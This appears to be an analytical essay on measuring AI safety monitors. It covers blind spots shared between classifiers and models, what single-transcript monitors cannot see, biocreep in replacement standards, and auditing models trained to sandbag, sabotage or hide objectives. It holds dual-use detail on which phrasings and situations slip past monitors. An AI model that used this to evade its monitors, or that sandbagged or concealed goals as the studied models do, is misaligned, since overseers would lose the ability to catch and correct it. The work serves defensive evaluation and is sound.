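Sometimes researchers can identify the cue that several monitors share. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) took 647 harmful requests from three benchmarks and used a language model to write three versions of each that made the same request with varying explicitness. Two people checked 100 of these sets. One judged that the request had stayed the same in 97 of them, and the other in all 100.

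Karne sent each version eight times to Gemma-4-31B, an open model. It gave at least one answer to 12 of the most explicit versions and to 340 of the least explicit. For 344 requests, it refused the most explicit version but answered a less explicit one. Two automated graders compared the answers with the original requests, and both found at least one harmful answer for 297 of the 344.

Seven monitors then scored the same requests. Four were misuse classifiers that read the text, and two were activation probes on Gemma. The seventh, Latent Guard, compares Gemma's internal state with its state on known harmful and harmless requests. Karne set each threshold so that the monitor flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary requests. The recall figures below are for the least explicit versions.

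| Monitor | Recall on requests the model refused | Recall on requests the model answered | Ratio | Missed, of the 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 2.1 | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 1.4 | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 1.1 | 153 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 3.2 | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 3.2 | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 2.8 | 261 |

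Every monitor caught refused requests more often than answered ones, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. On a second model, Qwen3-32B, the ratios for the four classifiers ranged from 1.0 to 3.4. Catching a request that the model would have refused anyway prevents no harm, so ordinary recall overstates what these monitors add.

The model might be answering milder requests, which monitors would also be less likely to flag. Karne therefore split the requests into eight categories of harm, and the combined ratio for the four classifiers stayed above one in each. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because severity varies within a category. Comparing more and less explicit versions of the same requests gives stronger evidence. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the most explicit versions and 15% of the least explicit.

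Karne also changed Qwen3Guard's internal state without changing the text, imitating the average difference between the least and most explicit versions of the requests. This raised the share of answered requests that Qwen3Guard flagged from 26% to 100%. A random change of the same size had no effect. A change derived only from harmless requests raised the share to 96%, which suggests that the classifier treats explicitness itself as a sign of harm. Gemma's internal measure of harm also fell as the wording became less explicit. The probes and Latent Guard read that internal state, so they tend to fail on the same requests as the model they are meant to protect.

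Combining monitors helped very little. When each kept its own threshold, the best pair missed 108 of the 344 requests instead of 153, but the pair's false-alarm rate was 1.8%. At that rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116. To keep a combination's false-alarm rate at 1%, each monitor in it must flag fewer requests. All seven combined in this way missed 184 requests, more than the best single monitor.

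Fifteen of the 21 pairs of monitors missed more requests together than would be expected if their errors were unrelated. The excess was small. It was largest for WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, which both missed 203 of the 344 requests, when 180 would be expected. These figures may understate the monitors' shared blind spot, because the 344 requests are already the ones whose wording makes them hard to catch. Most of the overlap appears only when easier requests are included.

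Llama Guard 3 missed 85% of the least explicit versions and 6% of the most explicit ones. Qwen3Guard missed 60% and 1%. If their misses were unrelated within each level, the two classifiers would still both miss about 330 of the 1,294 requests at these two levels. Calculating from their overall miss rates of 45.5% and 30.5% instead gives only about 180. The extra 150 shared misses come from the wording, which makes the same requests hard for both classifiers.

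An ordinary benchmark would hardly reveal this weakness, because only 14 of the 647 original requests were at the least explicit level. Using an older monitor to label more realistic requests could also hide it. If Llama Guard 3 supplied the ground truth for the least explicit versions, about 96% of those that Gemma answered would count as harmless.

Retraining reduced the problem but had a drawback. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the remaining 197, setting the threshold each time to flag 1% of ordinary requests. The model had answered the least explicit version of 105 of those 197.

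| Training | Recall on answered requests | False alarms on less explicit harmless requests | False alarms on harmless requests containing a harm-related word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests at all three levels | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests at all three levels | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| As above, with more harmless examples and a penalty for changing scores on harmless text | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

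In the second row, the classifier had seen less explicit wording only in harmful requests, so it learned to treat that wording as dangerous. Harmless examples at the same levels of explicitness mostly corrected this. Adding 1,350 safe requests that resembled harmful ones barely reduced false alarms on harm-related words and eliminated the classifier's gains on other benchmarks.

The 89% in the third row is probably too high for real traffic, because the test requests came from the same benchmarks and the same rewriting process as the training requests. On 24 benchmarks not used to train the classifier, average recall rose less, from 44% to 55%.

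### Dangers that one record can't show

Retraining can't help if the monitor's input lacks the necessary evidence. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) studied an assistant that serves several customers and might reveal one customer's data to another. When a user asks for a personal detail and the assistant gives a plausible value, the transcript looks the same whether the value belongs to the user or to someone else. Running the assistant again with only the other customer's data changed can distinguish the two cases. If the answer changes, the assistant is leaking that customer's data.

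Xu scores monitors by balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless cases correctly passed, so guessing scores 50%. For a monitor that reads one transcript, the highest possible score is:

maximum balanced accuracy = ½ + ½TV

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the transcripts of leaking and non-leaking runs differ. It is 0 if they look alike on average and 1 if they never overlap. Xu controlled TV by making some leaked values the wrong type for the question, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. If half the leaks have the wrong type, TV is 0.5 and no monitor can score above 75%.

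Nine language models scored about 50% when the transcripts looked alike, which is the best any monitor could do. When every leaked value was the wrong type, a 20-line program that checked the type scored 100%, while the models averaged 60.9%. Telling seven of the models to check whether the value suited the question raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%, so most of the gap between the models and the program was not due to a lack of ability.

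When the transcripts looked alike, the models needed both a second run and instructions for comparing the two.

| | No comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4% (the model had to imagine the second run) |
| Two runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |

Comparing two runs can also miss leaks, because someone must decide what to compare. Models that compared only the requested detail caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail but just 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. Models that compared everything caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of the clean cases, because an assistant rarely words a reply the same way twice.

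A human reviewer who reads only one transcript faces the same limit as a model that does. If a company uses that reviewer's verdicts to benchmark a monitor that also reads one transcript, neither the reviewer nor the monitor can identify a leak of a plausible value. Adding reviewers or using a more capable monitor would not change this.

Two model judges missed the same fault in Xu's own benchmark. In its first version, Xu had written a pair of values for each of 40 questions, one for the user and one for another customer. The judges, both leading models, approved all 40 questions as impossible to solve from a single transcript. A simple statistical test showed that they were wrong. In 25 of the 28 pairs that could be ordered, the other customer's value was the larger or later one, and chance would produce a split that uneven about three times in 100,000. A monitor could therefore beat guessing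 by flagging large values, and the models under test had done so. After Xu replaced the pairs with randomly assigned values, three of the original findings no longer held.

A missing document can have the same effect as a missing run. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, asked three judges to find errors in generated text, with and without the source the text was supposed to follow. On one dataset, their balanced accuracy was 56.5% to 58.7% without the source and 77.5% to 79.5% with it. Access to the source made a much larger difference than the choice of judge, even though the judges' prices differed by a factor of at least ten.

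In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not give enough information. A judge that was given only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it was also given the passages, it flagged that the first one included a price range. The reply sounded suitably cautious, and nothing in it revealed the mistake.

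A judge can get the evidence it lacks without seeing the whole source. In the same study, the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of the recall achieved with the full source. For a safety monitor, it is hard to select that part without already knowing where the danger is.

A comparator with different information may therefore expose more of a monitor's misses than another model with the same information. For example, Auto mode's classifier does not receive tool output, but the reviewer in Auto-review does. Testing both on the same actions could reveal dangers that are visible only in that output, although instructions hidden there might also mislead the reviewer.

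### Coverage that changes with the system

A monitor's recall also depends on the system it watches. If engineers improve that system, it may stop making the mistakes the monitor catches but keep making those the monitor misses. Popov and Strigini raised this possibility in 2010, and Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli tested it on a simulated self-driving car in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022).

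A neural network drove the car, and a separate monitor used laser sensors to detect obstacles and brake. The researchers saved five versions of the driver during training and tested them all with the same monitor. Coverage is the share of the driver's crashes that the monitor prevents. The first, second and fifth versions gave these results in the lightest traffic:

| | First version | Second version | Fifth version |
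|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Monitor's coverage | 76% | 76% | 57% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.228 | 0.120 | 0.125 |

The bottom row is the crash rate without the monitor multiplied by the share of crashes the monitor fails to prevent. Between the second and fifth versions of the driver, the crash rate without the monitor fell by 42%, but the car with the monitor became slightly less safe. With twice as many other vehicles on the road, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second without the monitor, but 18% more often with it.

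The fifth version crashed 0.174 times per km with the monitor, averaged over four levels of traffic. Engineers who assumed the same coverage as for the second version would have predicted 0.107.

The car was far from roadworthy. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is. They conclude that engineers must test the driver and monitor together after every change to the driver.

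Karne's figures have a similar pattern. Llama Guard 3 flagged 15% of the least explicit requests, which would be its recall if it protected a model that answered everything. Gemma refused nearly half of these requests by itself, and Llama Guard 3 flagged only 4% of the ones Gemma answered.

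## When the old method's error rate becomes the standard

A company can use an old method as the answer key for its replacement, or it can find the right answers some other way and require only that the new monitor make no more mistakes than the old method did. This relative bar avoids the scoring errors of a faulty answer key, but it treats the old method's error rate as acceptable. An absolute bar, such as "catch at least 95% of dangerous actions", does not depend on how good the old method was.

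### The bar for permission checkers

Anthropic set a relative standard for auto mode, which had to be "as safe or safer than an average user clicking through prompts". That standard is low, since the testers in the planted-command study blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Users approved 93% of requests according to Anthropic's March 2026 post and 97% according to its August one, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many users approve by reflex. By contrast, they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes.

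An approval rate is a poor measure of vigilance, because even a perfectly careful user would approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are dangerous, and users approve 97% of all requests but reject only 13.6% of the dangerous ones. They reject 3,000 requests, of which about 14 are dangerous. If they also rejected the other 86 dangerous requests, the approval rate would fall only to 96.9%.

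Auto-review's 99.1% approval rate on requests that users had already approved would also make a poor safety standard. If 2% of those requests were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve only 98% and score below Auto-review.

In the separate safety tests by Trębacz and colleagues, Auto-review refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user authorised, and 99.3% of actions caused by three kinds of prompt injection. The second figure drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, though the researchers say most of the missed cases were not serious enough to block. They don't report how humans scored on the same cases, so these figures don't show how Auto-review compares with the users it replaces.

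In March, Anthropic said that whether auto mode was an improvement depended on what it was compared with. The classifier missed 17% of a set of overeager actions from real sessions. Anthropic called this a substantial improvement for people who skip all permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action. The August comparison was with the average user, who falls somewhere between the two.

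### Arguments over the relative bar

The best argument for a relative bar is that the real alternative is a tired human or no check at all. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. About half of active command-line users had written rules to allow some shell commands without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. An absolute bar can then keep the worse method in place. If Anthropic had required auto mode to block 95% of the planted commands, auto mode, which blocked 89%, would have failed, and users would have kept approving 86% of those commands.

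A company that rejects a monitor could instead restrict what the agent can do until the monitor improves. But Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's sandbox limits frustrate users, and that some switch to Full Access mode, which removes the limits.

One objection to the relative bar is that it allows known failures. In March, Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but treated weak evidence of the user's consent as sufficient. The company had not found a fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A monitor with this fault can still pass if the average user does worse. Passing doesn't prevent later improvements, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information and stricter rules. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, but that protects careful users only if they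 recognise such a change before the agent makes it.

A single comparison can also hide which kinds of harm the monitor misses. In the March tests, auto mode missed 17% of the overeager actions but only 5.7% of synthetic attempts to leak data. A user might be better at noticing one of these and worse at the other. Anthropic compared auto mode with people in several ways, including on real sessions, but no published comparison gives a human miss rate for each kind of harm.

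Finally, automation changes how much agents do unsupervised. Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review, and Anthropic's business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to code). The number of dangerous actions that get through is the number attempted multiplied by the miss rate. At the rates in the planted-command study, agents would have to attempt almost eight times as many dangerous actions before auto mode let more through than the testers did. The objection is therefore weak when the monitor is compared with an inattentive user, but stronger when the two miss rates are close. If a careful reviewer and a monitor both miss 10%, and the agent attempts 25% more dangerous actions under the monitor, 25% more get through. A reviewer who is watching may also notice damage and stop the agent early, which a comparison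 of miss rates doesn't measure.

### Non-inferiority tests

Medical researchers have a formal version of the relative bar. When an effective drug exists, giving patients a placebo is usually unethical, so a trial compares the new drug with the existing one. If the new drug is safer or easier to take, doctors may accept a slightly smaller benefit. *Study Design Considerations for the Evaluation of Pancreatic Enzyme Replacement Therapy*, a paper on trials in cystic fibrosis, defines the non-inferiority margin as the largest clinically acceptable loss of efficacy.

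Researchers calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two drugs. They call the new drug non-inferior only if the whole interval lies within the margin. Failing to find a significant difference doesn't establish non-inferiority, because small trials seldom find one. Biswas (2016), in *Method Comparison Study for Diagnostic Devices with Dichotomous Output*, warns against the same inference in comparisons of diagnostic tests.

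Suppose an old monitor catches 95% of planted cases, a new one catches 94% of a separate set of the same size, and the margin is 3 points.

| Cases per monitor | 95% interval for the change in recall | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | −4.2 to +2.2 points | Non-inferiority not shown |
| 10,000 | −1.6 to −0.4 points | Non-inferior |

With 400 cases, the new monitor fails the non-inferiority test even though it may be better than the old one. It passes with 10,000 cases, despite almost certainly being worse, because "non-inferior" means "not worse by more than the margin".

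The size of the margin therefore matters. One method that the FDA recommends for drugs takes a cautious estimate of the old drug's benefit from placebo-controlled trials and typically requires the new drug to preserve at least half of it. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, describe a second limit, based on how much loss is clinically acceptable, and the narrower of the two applies. For a monitor, the equivalent of a placebo is no monitor, so preserving half the benefit of a monitor with 95% recall would allow recall to fall to 47.5%. A company would also need a limit based on acceptable harm.

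A poorly run trial makes the non-inferiority margin easier to meet. If a tenth of patients switch to the other treatment, the two groups become more alike, and the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to as much as 10%, according to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*. Easy test cases similarly reduce the measured difference between monitors. If a new monitor's catch rate on hard cases is 6 percentage points lower than the old one's, but half the test consists of easy cases that both monitors catch, the measured difference is only 3 points.

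### Biocreep

Each new drug may also become the comparator for the next one. If each is slightly worse than the last, a series of successful trials can end with the approval of a drug that doesn't work. Researchers call this decline biocreep, and it can happen to monitors too. The table shows the lowest recall that a 3-point margin permits after each of five replacements, when each new monitor is compared only with the one it replaces.

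| Monitor | Lowest permitted recall | Misses per 1,000 dangerous cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 50 |
| First replacement | 92% | 80 |
| Second | 89% | 110 |
| Third | 86% | 140 |
| Fourth | 83% | 170 |
| Fifth | 80% | 200 |

All five monitors can pass, yet the last misses four times as many dangerous cases as the original. This extreme case is unlikely, because a monitor that is exactly 3 points worse has only about a 1 in 40 chance of passing each test. But if each monitor lost 2 points and the tests used 100,000 cases per monitor, the monitors would almost always pass, and recall would end at 85%.

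If each monitor also provides the ground truth for testing the next, the scores may not show the decline. Suppose the first monitor has a true recall of 95% and is replaced five times. No monitor raises false alarms, and each replacement catches 97% of what its predecessor caught and nothing else. Every replacement would have a measured recall of 97%, while true recall would fall to about 82% by the fifth.

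How often biocreep happens is less clear. *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) simulated series of 11 trials. The first trial in each series tested a new drug against a placebo, and the next ten tested new drugs against an approved one. In those ten, a new drug had to preserve half the approved drug's benefit. When the new drugs were on average somewhat weaker than the first, only 0.6% of the series led to the approval of an ineffective drug, and none led to the approval of a harmful one.

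The results were worse when the old drug's effect changed between trials. When the share of patients who could benefit from any of the drugs fell steadily from 95% to 45%, up to 16.3% of the series approved an ineffective drug, depending on the other assumptions. Ignoring the uncertainty in the old drug's estimated benefit raised this to as much as 48%. The series that approved an ineffective drug tended to start with a trial that overestimated the first drug's effect.

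These conditions are likely for AI monitors. Agents and attacks change between tests, and a monitor's recall can change with them. In the simulated car, for example, the monitor prevented a smaller share of crashes after the driver improved. A benchmark with shared errors can also overstate the first monitor's recall.

Evidence from real drug trials is mixed. Karst (2010), in *GAO Issues Report on Non-Inferiority Studies*, reports that concern in the US Congress led the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to examine the FDA's use of non-inferiority trials, and that the GAO found no evidence of biocreep. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, found that, in 63 completed trials, the new treatments were on average slightly better than the old ones, and concluded that biocreep "is not imminent, at least on average".

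Gladstone and Vach later examined the margins in 174 trials and calculated the probability that a treatment declared non-inferior was even slightly worse than the old one. The median was 56%, assuming that 69% of the new treatments tested were worse. Assuming half were worse, the average was 36%. Margins therefore filter out some inferior treatments, but the protection depends heavily on what companies choose to test.

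*A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, recommends basing margins at least partly on the original placebo-controlled trials, not only on the latest comparison. An AI company could keep its original monitor and compare every replacement with it on the same new planted cases. With a total allowance of 3 points, the second replacement in the table would fail. Rerunning an old monitor is much easier than repeating a placebo trial, if the company can still run the monitor's underlying model.

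### Medical devices and their predecessors

Nearly all medical devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) process. The National Academies explain that the FDA must determine that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already authorised, called the predicate. For diagnostic tests, Biswas points out that high agreement with an older device is meaningful only if the older one is already known to perform acceptably.

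A predicate may have serious faults. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined 156 devices subject to Class I recalls, the most serious kind, from 2017 to 2021. The researchers could identify predicates for 127 of them, and 56 (44%) had a predicate that had also had a Class I recall. Devices authorised on the basis of a recalled predicate were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have a later Class I recall.

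A larger study from the University of Minnesota covered more than 35,000 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018. Devices that cited three or more predicates with ongoing recalls were about 81% more likely to be recalled than devices that cited no such predicates. Some types of device are riskier than others, so neither study proves that the comparison process caused the recalls. But both suggest that an earlier device's safety record should affect whether new devices can be compared to it.

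### Floors, separate bars and expected damage

A company can add a fixed minimum performance requirement to a standard based on the old method's error rate, set a separate standard for each kind of harm, or limit the expected damage. These approaches can lead to different decisions, as in the invented example below, in which a monitor replaces a human reviewer.

| | Deleting local files | Deleting production data | Total |
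|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions per month | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Reviewer's misses | 450 (50%) | 20 (20%) | 470 (47%) |
| Monitor's misses | 45 (5%) | 30 (30%) | 75 (7.5%) |
| Damage per miss | $1,000 | $100,000 | |
| Damage with the reviewer | $450,000 | $2,000,000 | $2,450,000 |
| Damage with the monitor | $45,000 | $3,000,000 | $3,045,000 |

The monitor's overall recall is 92.5%, compared with 53% for the reviewer, so it would pass a fixed floor of 90%. However, it misses more deletions of production data, so it would fail a standard that required it to match the reviewer on each kind of harm. Expected damage rises by 24%. If the agent then did 25% more work with the same mix of actions, monthly damage would reach about $3.8 million.

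A floor is the simplest protection against biocreep, but the company has to choose its level, and an easier test set effectively lowers it. Separate bars for each kind of harm require enough test cases of every kind, and they can't cover a kind that nobody thought to test. They also make a monitor more likely to fail by chance. A monitor with a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only about a 60% chance of passing them all.

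A limit on expected damage accounts for both the severity of harm and how much the agent does. But it is the hardest standard to apply, because the company must estimate how many dangerous actions agents attempt, including those nobody notices, and how much damage rare disasters would do. Companies could use it where they have good data and set separate standards for the most severe harms.

Auto mode already treats one kind of harm differently. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, even at the user's request. The rule is absolute, but it doesn't guarantee any particular recall, because the classifier can still fail to recognise the action.

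### Company policies and the EU code of practice

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, set an absolute standard. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy specified the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable as models became more capable. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026.

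The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter has no specific rule for replacing one safety monitor with another. Signatories may proceed with a model only if they determine that the total remaining large-scale risk is acceptable. Each company defines and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, and must add a safety margin in case safeguards fail or are circumvented.

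The code does allow some relative comparisons. A company may replace a listed security measure, such as one that protects a model from theft, if the alternative achieves the same objective. The introductory text also welcomes more efficient methods with "equal or superior safety or security outcomes", but doesn't specify how to demonstrate those outcomes.

The most detailed comparison is between whole models. Under the *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a company can skip some requirements, such as outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must not score materially higher on capability tests, and there must be no known difference in safeguards that would foreseeably and materially increase risk. The reference model must have completed a full risk assessment or have been on the market before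 the code was published, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. If the reference model later loses that status, the company has six months to find another or meet the requirements it skipped.

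## Ground truth that does not come from an earlier reviewer

A company has to know how many dangerous cases a monitor misses, whether it sets a relative bar or an absolute one. It can learn something about this without an earlier reviewer's verdicts. Testers can plant dangerous cases themselves, change one detail of a task and compare what an agent does with and without the change, or wait for harm to come to light. None of these methods covers every kind of danger, and the kinds they leave out may be the ones the monitor misses.

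### False threats in airport X-ray images

Airport screeners look for weapons in X-ray images of passengers' bags. Real bombs are too rare for an airport to measure its screeners' recall from them, so many airports use threat image projection, in which software sometimes adds a prerecorded image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray image of a real bag. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and learns at once whether the software had added one. If it had, the screener inspects the bag again without the added image.

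Airports insert images of prohibited items into the X-ray scans of 1% to 4% of bags, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025). The researchers analysed nearly 1.2 million inserted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose hit rate on the inserted images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

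However, screeners caught 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the inserted images. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who catches 90% of inserted images is unlikely to catch 90% of actual threats. The inserted images were therefore more useful for ranking screeners than for measuring their recall.

One reason is that some inserted images look unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 of them. The screeners considered 34% unrealistic, either because the threat seemed to pass through another object or because no terrorist would have left it there, as with a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 8% for threats the software placed in a bag or suitcase and 65% for threats it placed among loose items in a tray.

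An AI monitor could learn to recognise features that show a case was planted, instead of the danger itself. The small Mistral monitor that did suspiciously well on prompts written by a related model may have done this. If these features help one monitor more than another, even the ranking of the monitors can be wrong.

Planting threats can also change how reviewers behave. People miss rare targets more often than common ones, and airports insert threats partly to keep screeners alert. A hit rate measured while threats appear in 3% of bags may therefore be higher than it would be without planting. A monitor that judges each action separately doesn't become more alert, so frequent planting could favour human reviewers in a comparison. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers avoided most of this problem by planting one command per session.

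### Models with a planted behaviour

Researchers can also train a model to behave badly in a specific way, check that it does, and ask auditors who don't know the behaviour to find it. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal this objective. Three of four human teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

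Human teams can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so researchers have begun using AI agents as auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes one that uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours. AuditBench is a larger test, with 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers.

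Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on example conversations and others on invented documents describing the behaviour. Many of these models confessed when asked, but a model that was really hiding something might not, so the researchers trained the models not to confess, using a weaker and a stronger method. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two ways of planting them and the two methods of training against confession gives 56 models.

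The auditor, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. It succeeded if another language model judged that at least one guess was a match. The researchers ran it 16 times per model with each set of tools.

| Auditor's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second model that writes many passages for the target to continue | 58.0% |
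| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri, an automated red-teaming tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changes to the target's internal state meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% for models trained on documents with the weaker protection against confession, and 22.2% for models trained on conversations with the stronger protection. Most of the best tool's lead came from the document-trained models, which had learned from the kind of plain text that the tool asks them to continue. On the hardest models, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which training method best imitates misconduct that arises by accident, so these figures do not estimate how often an auditor would find such misconduct.

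The benchmark is more useful for finding which behaviours an auditor misses. Petri's transcripts drew the agent's attention towards some behaviours and away from others. With the transcripts, it identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone. But it identified a tendency to withhold information from users who might harm animals in only 37 runs, compared with 60 using chat alone.

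Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, whereas natural misconduct may have more diffuse causes. Auditors in these tests also know there is something to find, which auditors in practice do not.

In other respects, planted behaviours may be harder to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect models that deliberately underperform on tests. One team prepared two such models and three harmless ones, some with odd habits meant to mislead the auditors. The underperforming models scored at least 10 percentage points higher on some test when the prompt contained a secret password. This established that they had ability they were not using, without anyone having to interpret their answers.

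The auditors spent 160 person-hours on the five models and classified one correctly. They then received another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and classified two correctly. Random guessing would get 2.5 right on average. Five models are too few to estimate an error rate, but the result shows that careful auditors can fail badly.

Taylor and colleagues explain that direct training can produce a model that underperforms without writing down a plan to do so, which removes a clue that accidental underperformance might leave. But the password-based behaviour may be easier to undo. A single correct demonstration restored the underperforming models' full ability, and that might not work on a model with its own reasons to underperform.

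Planted models can also show where an audit loses evidence. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to evade the audit. A human working with an automated auditor distinguished all three from two benign models within two hours. The automated auditor's report and overall scores exposed only one. It had usually noticed the sabotage in individual transcripts, but lost the evidence when it summarised thousands of them. A better summary would have helped this audit more than better detection in each transcript.

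The most serious limit of planting is that people plant only what they can imagine. An auditor could find all 14 behaviours in AuditBench and still be unable to find a behaviour nobody planted. If the same engineers write a monitor's instructions and its planted cases, or if both are based on the same list of past incidents, anything overlooked will be missing from both. One response is to search for a monitor's failures and build the test from them. Anthropic did this in SLEIGHT-Bench (2026), a collection of evasive transcripts that exploit monitors' blind spots. Such a test is deliberately hard, so recall on it will usually be lower than on a broader mix of dangerous cases.

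### Changing one thing and comparing the results

A monitor might have to decide why a model did something, such as whether a hint influenced its answer. A human labeller would also have to guess. Guan, Wang and colleagues establish the answer by experiment in the OpenAI paper *Monitoring Monitorability*. They ask a model the same multiple-choice question many times, and in half the runs they add a hint, such as a claim that a professor chose D. The hint is the only difference between the two groups, so if the model picks D more often with it, the hint is the cause.

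A monitor then reads the model's written reasoning and judges whether the hint influenced the answer. Its instructions always state that the model received the hint, even when it didn't, so that the monitor can't use them to tell the groups apart.

The experiment establishes what caused the answers across a group of runs, but generally not in each run. In an example from the paper, a model without the hint guesses at random and picks D 25% of the time. When given the hint to pick D, it follows it 80% of the time and guesses otherwise. Out of 1,000 runs with the hint, it picks D about 850 times, 800 because it followed the hint and 50 by luck. The testers see only that D rose from 25% to 85%. They can conclude that the hint accounts for at least 600 of the 850 answers, or 71%, but they can't tell which ones.

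Even the number of answers the hint caused depends on what "caused" means. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) counts an outcome as caused by the hint only if it would not have occurred without the hint. If the model would otherwise have guessed at random, it would have picked D anyway in about 200 of the 800 runs in which it followed the hint, so the hint caused only about 600 of those answers, although it influenced the reasoning in all 800.

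Guan and colleagues therefore use a lenient form of recall. A monitor's recall is 100% if it flags at least the minimum share of answers that must be due to the hint, which is 71% in the example. Below that, its recall is the share it flags divided by the minimum. A monitor that flags 510 of the 850 answers (60%) has a lenient recall of 60 / 71, or 85%. One that flags 600 gets 100%, even if it misses 200 runs in which the model followed the hint. The problem shrinks when the model rarely gives the target answer without the hint, so Guan and colleagues recommend open-ended questions over multiple choice.

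The overall score also takes false alarms into account:

score = lenient recall × √[(1 − F₀)(1 − F₁)]

The monitor flags a share F₀ of the runs without the hint, and a share F₁ of the runs in which the model received the hint but didn't choose the hinted answer. If F₀ is 1% and F₁ is 4%, the monitor with a lenient recall of 85% scores 0.85 × 0.975, or 0.83.

For tests without an intervention, the score is recall multiplied by one minus the false-alarm rate, which the paper calls g-mean². A monitor that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25, and one that correctly classifies 99% of dangerous cases and 99% of harmless ones scores 0.98. Unlike precision, the score doesn't change with the proportion of dangerous cases. But it gives misses and false alarms equal weight, so a monitor that misses 20% of dangerous cases and flags 5% of harmless ones scores the same as one with those rates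 reversed. A company worried about rare disasters should look at the two rates separately.

Guan and colleagues found that GPT-5 Thinking worked much better as a monitor when it read only a model's reasoning than when it read only the model's actions and final answers. Models that reasoned at greater length were generally easier to monitor. OpenAI's models also tended to score higher than other developers' models, but every monitor was an OpenAI model too, which Guan and colleagues acknowledge may have inflated the OpenAI models' scores.

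Some of the paper's other tests also determine what the agent did without relying on a reviewer. If a coding task is impossible and the agent's code passes all the checks, the agent must have cheated. But in two other groups of tests, a model judge decides whether the agent lied about a failed task or seriously attempted sabotage, and the judge may miss the same misbehavior that the monitor misses.

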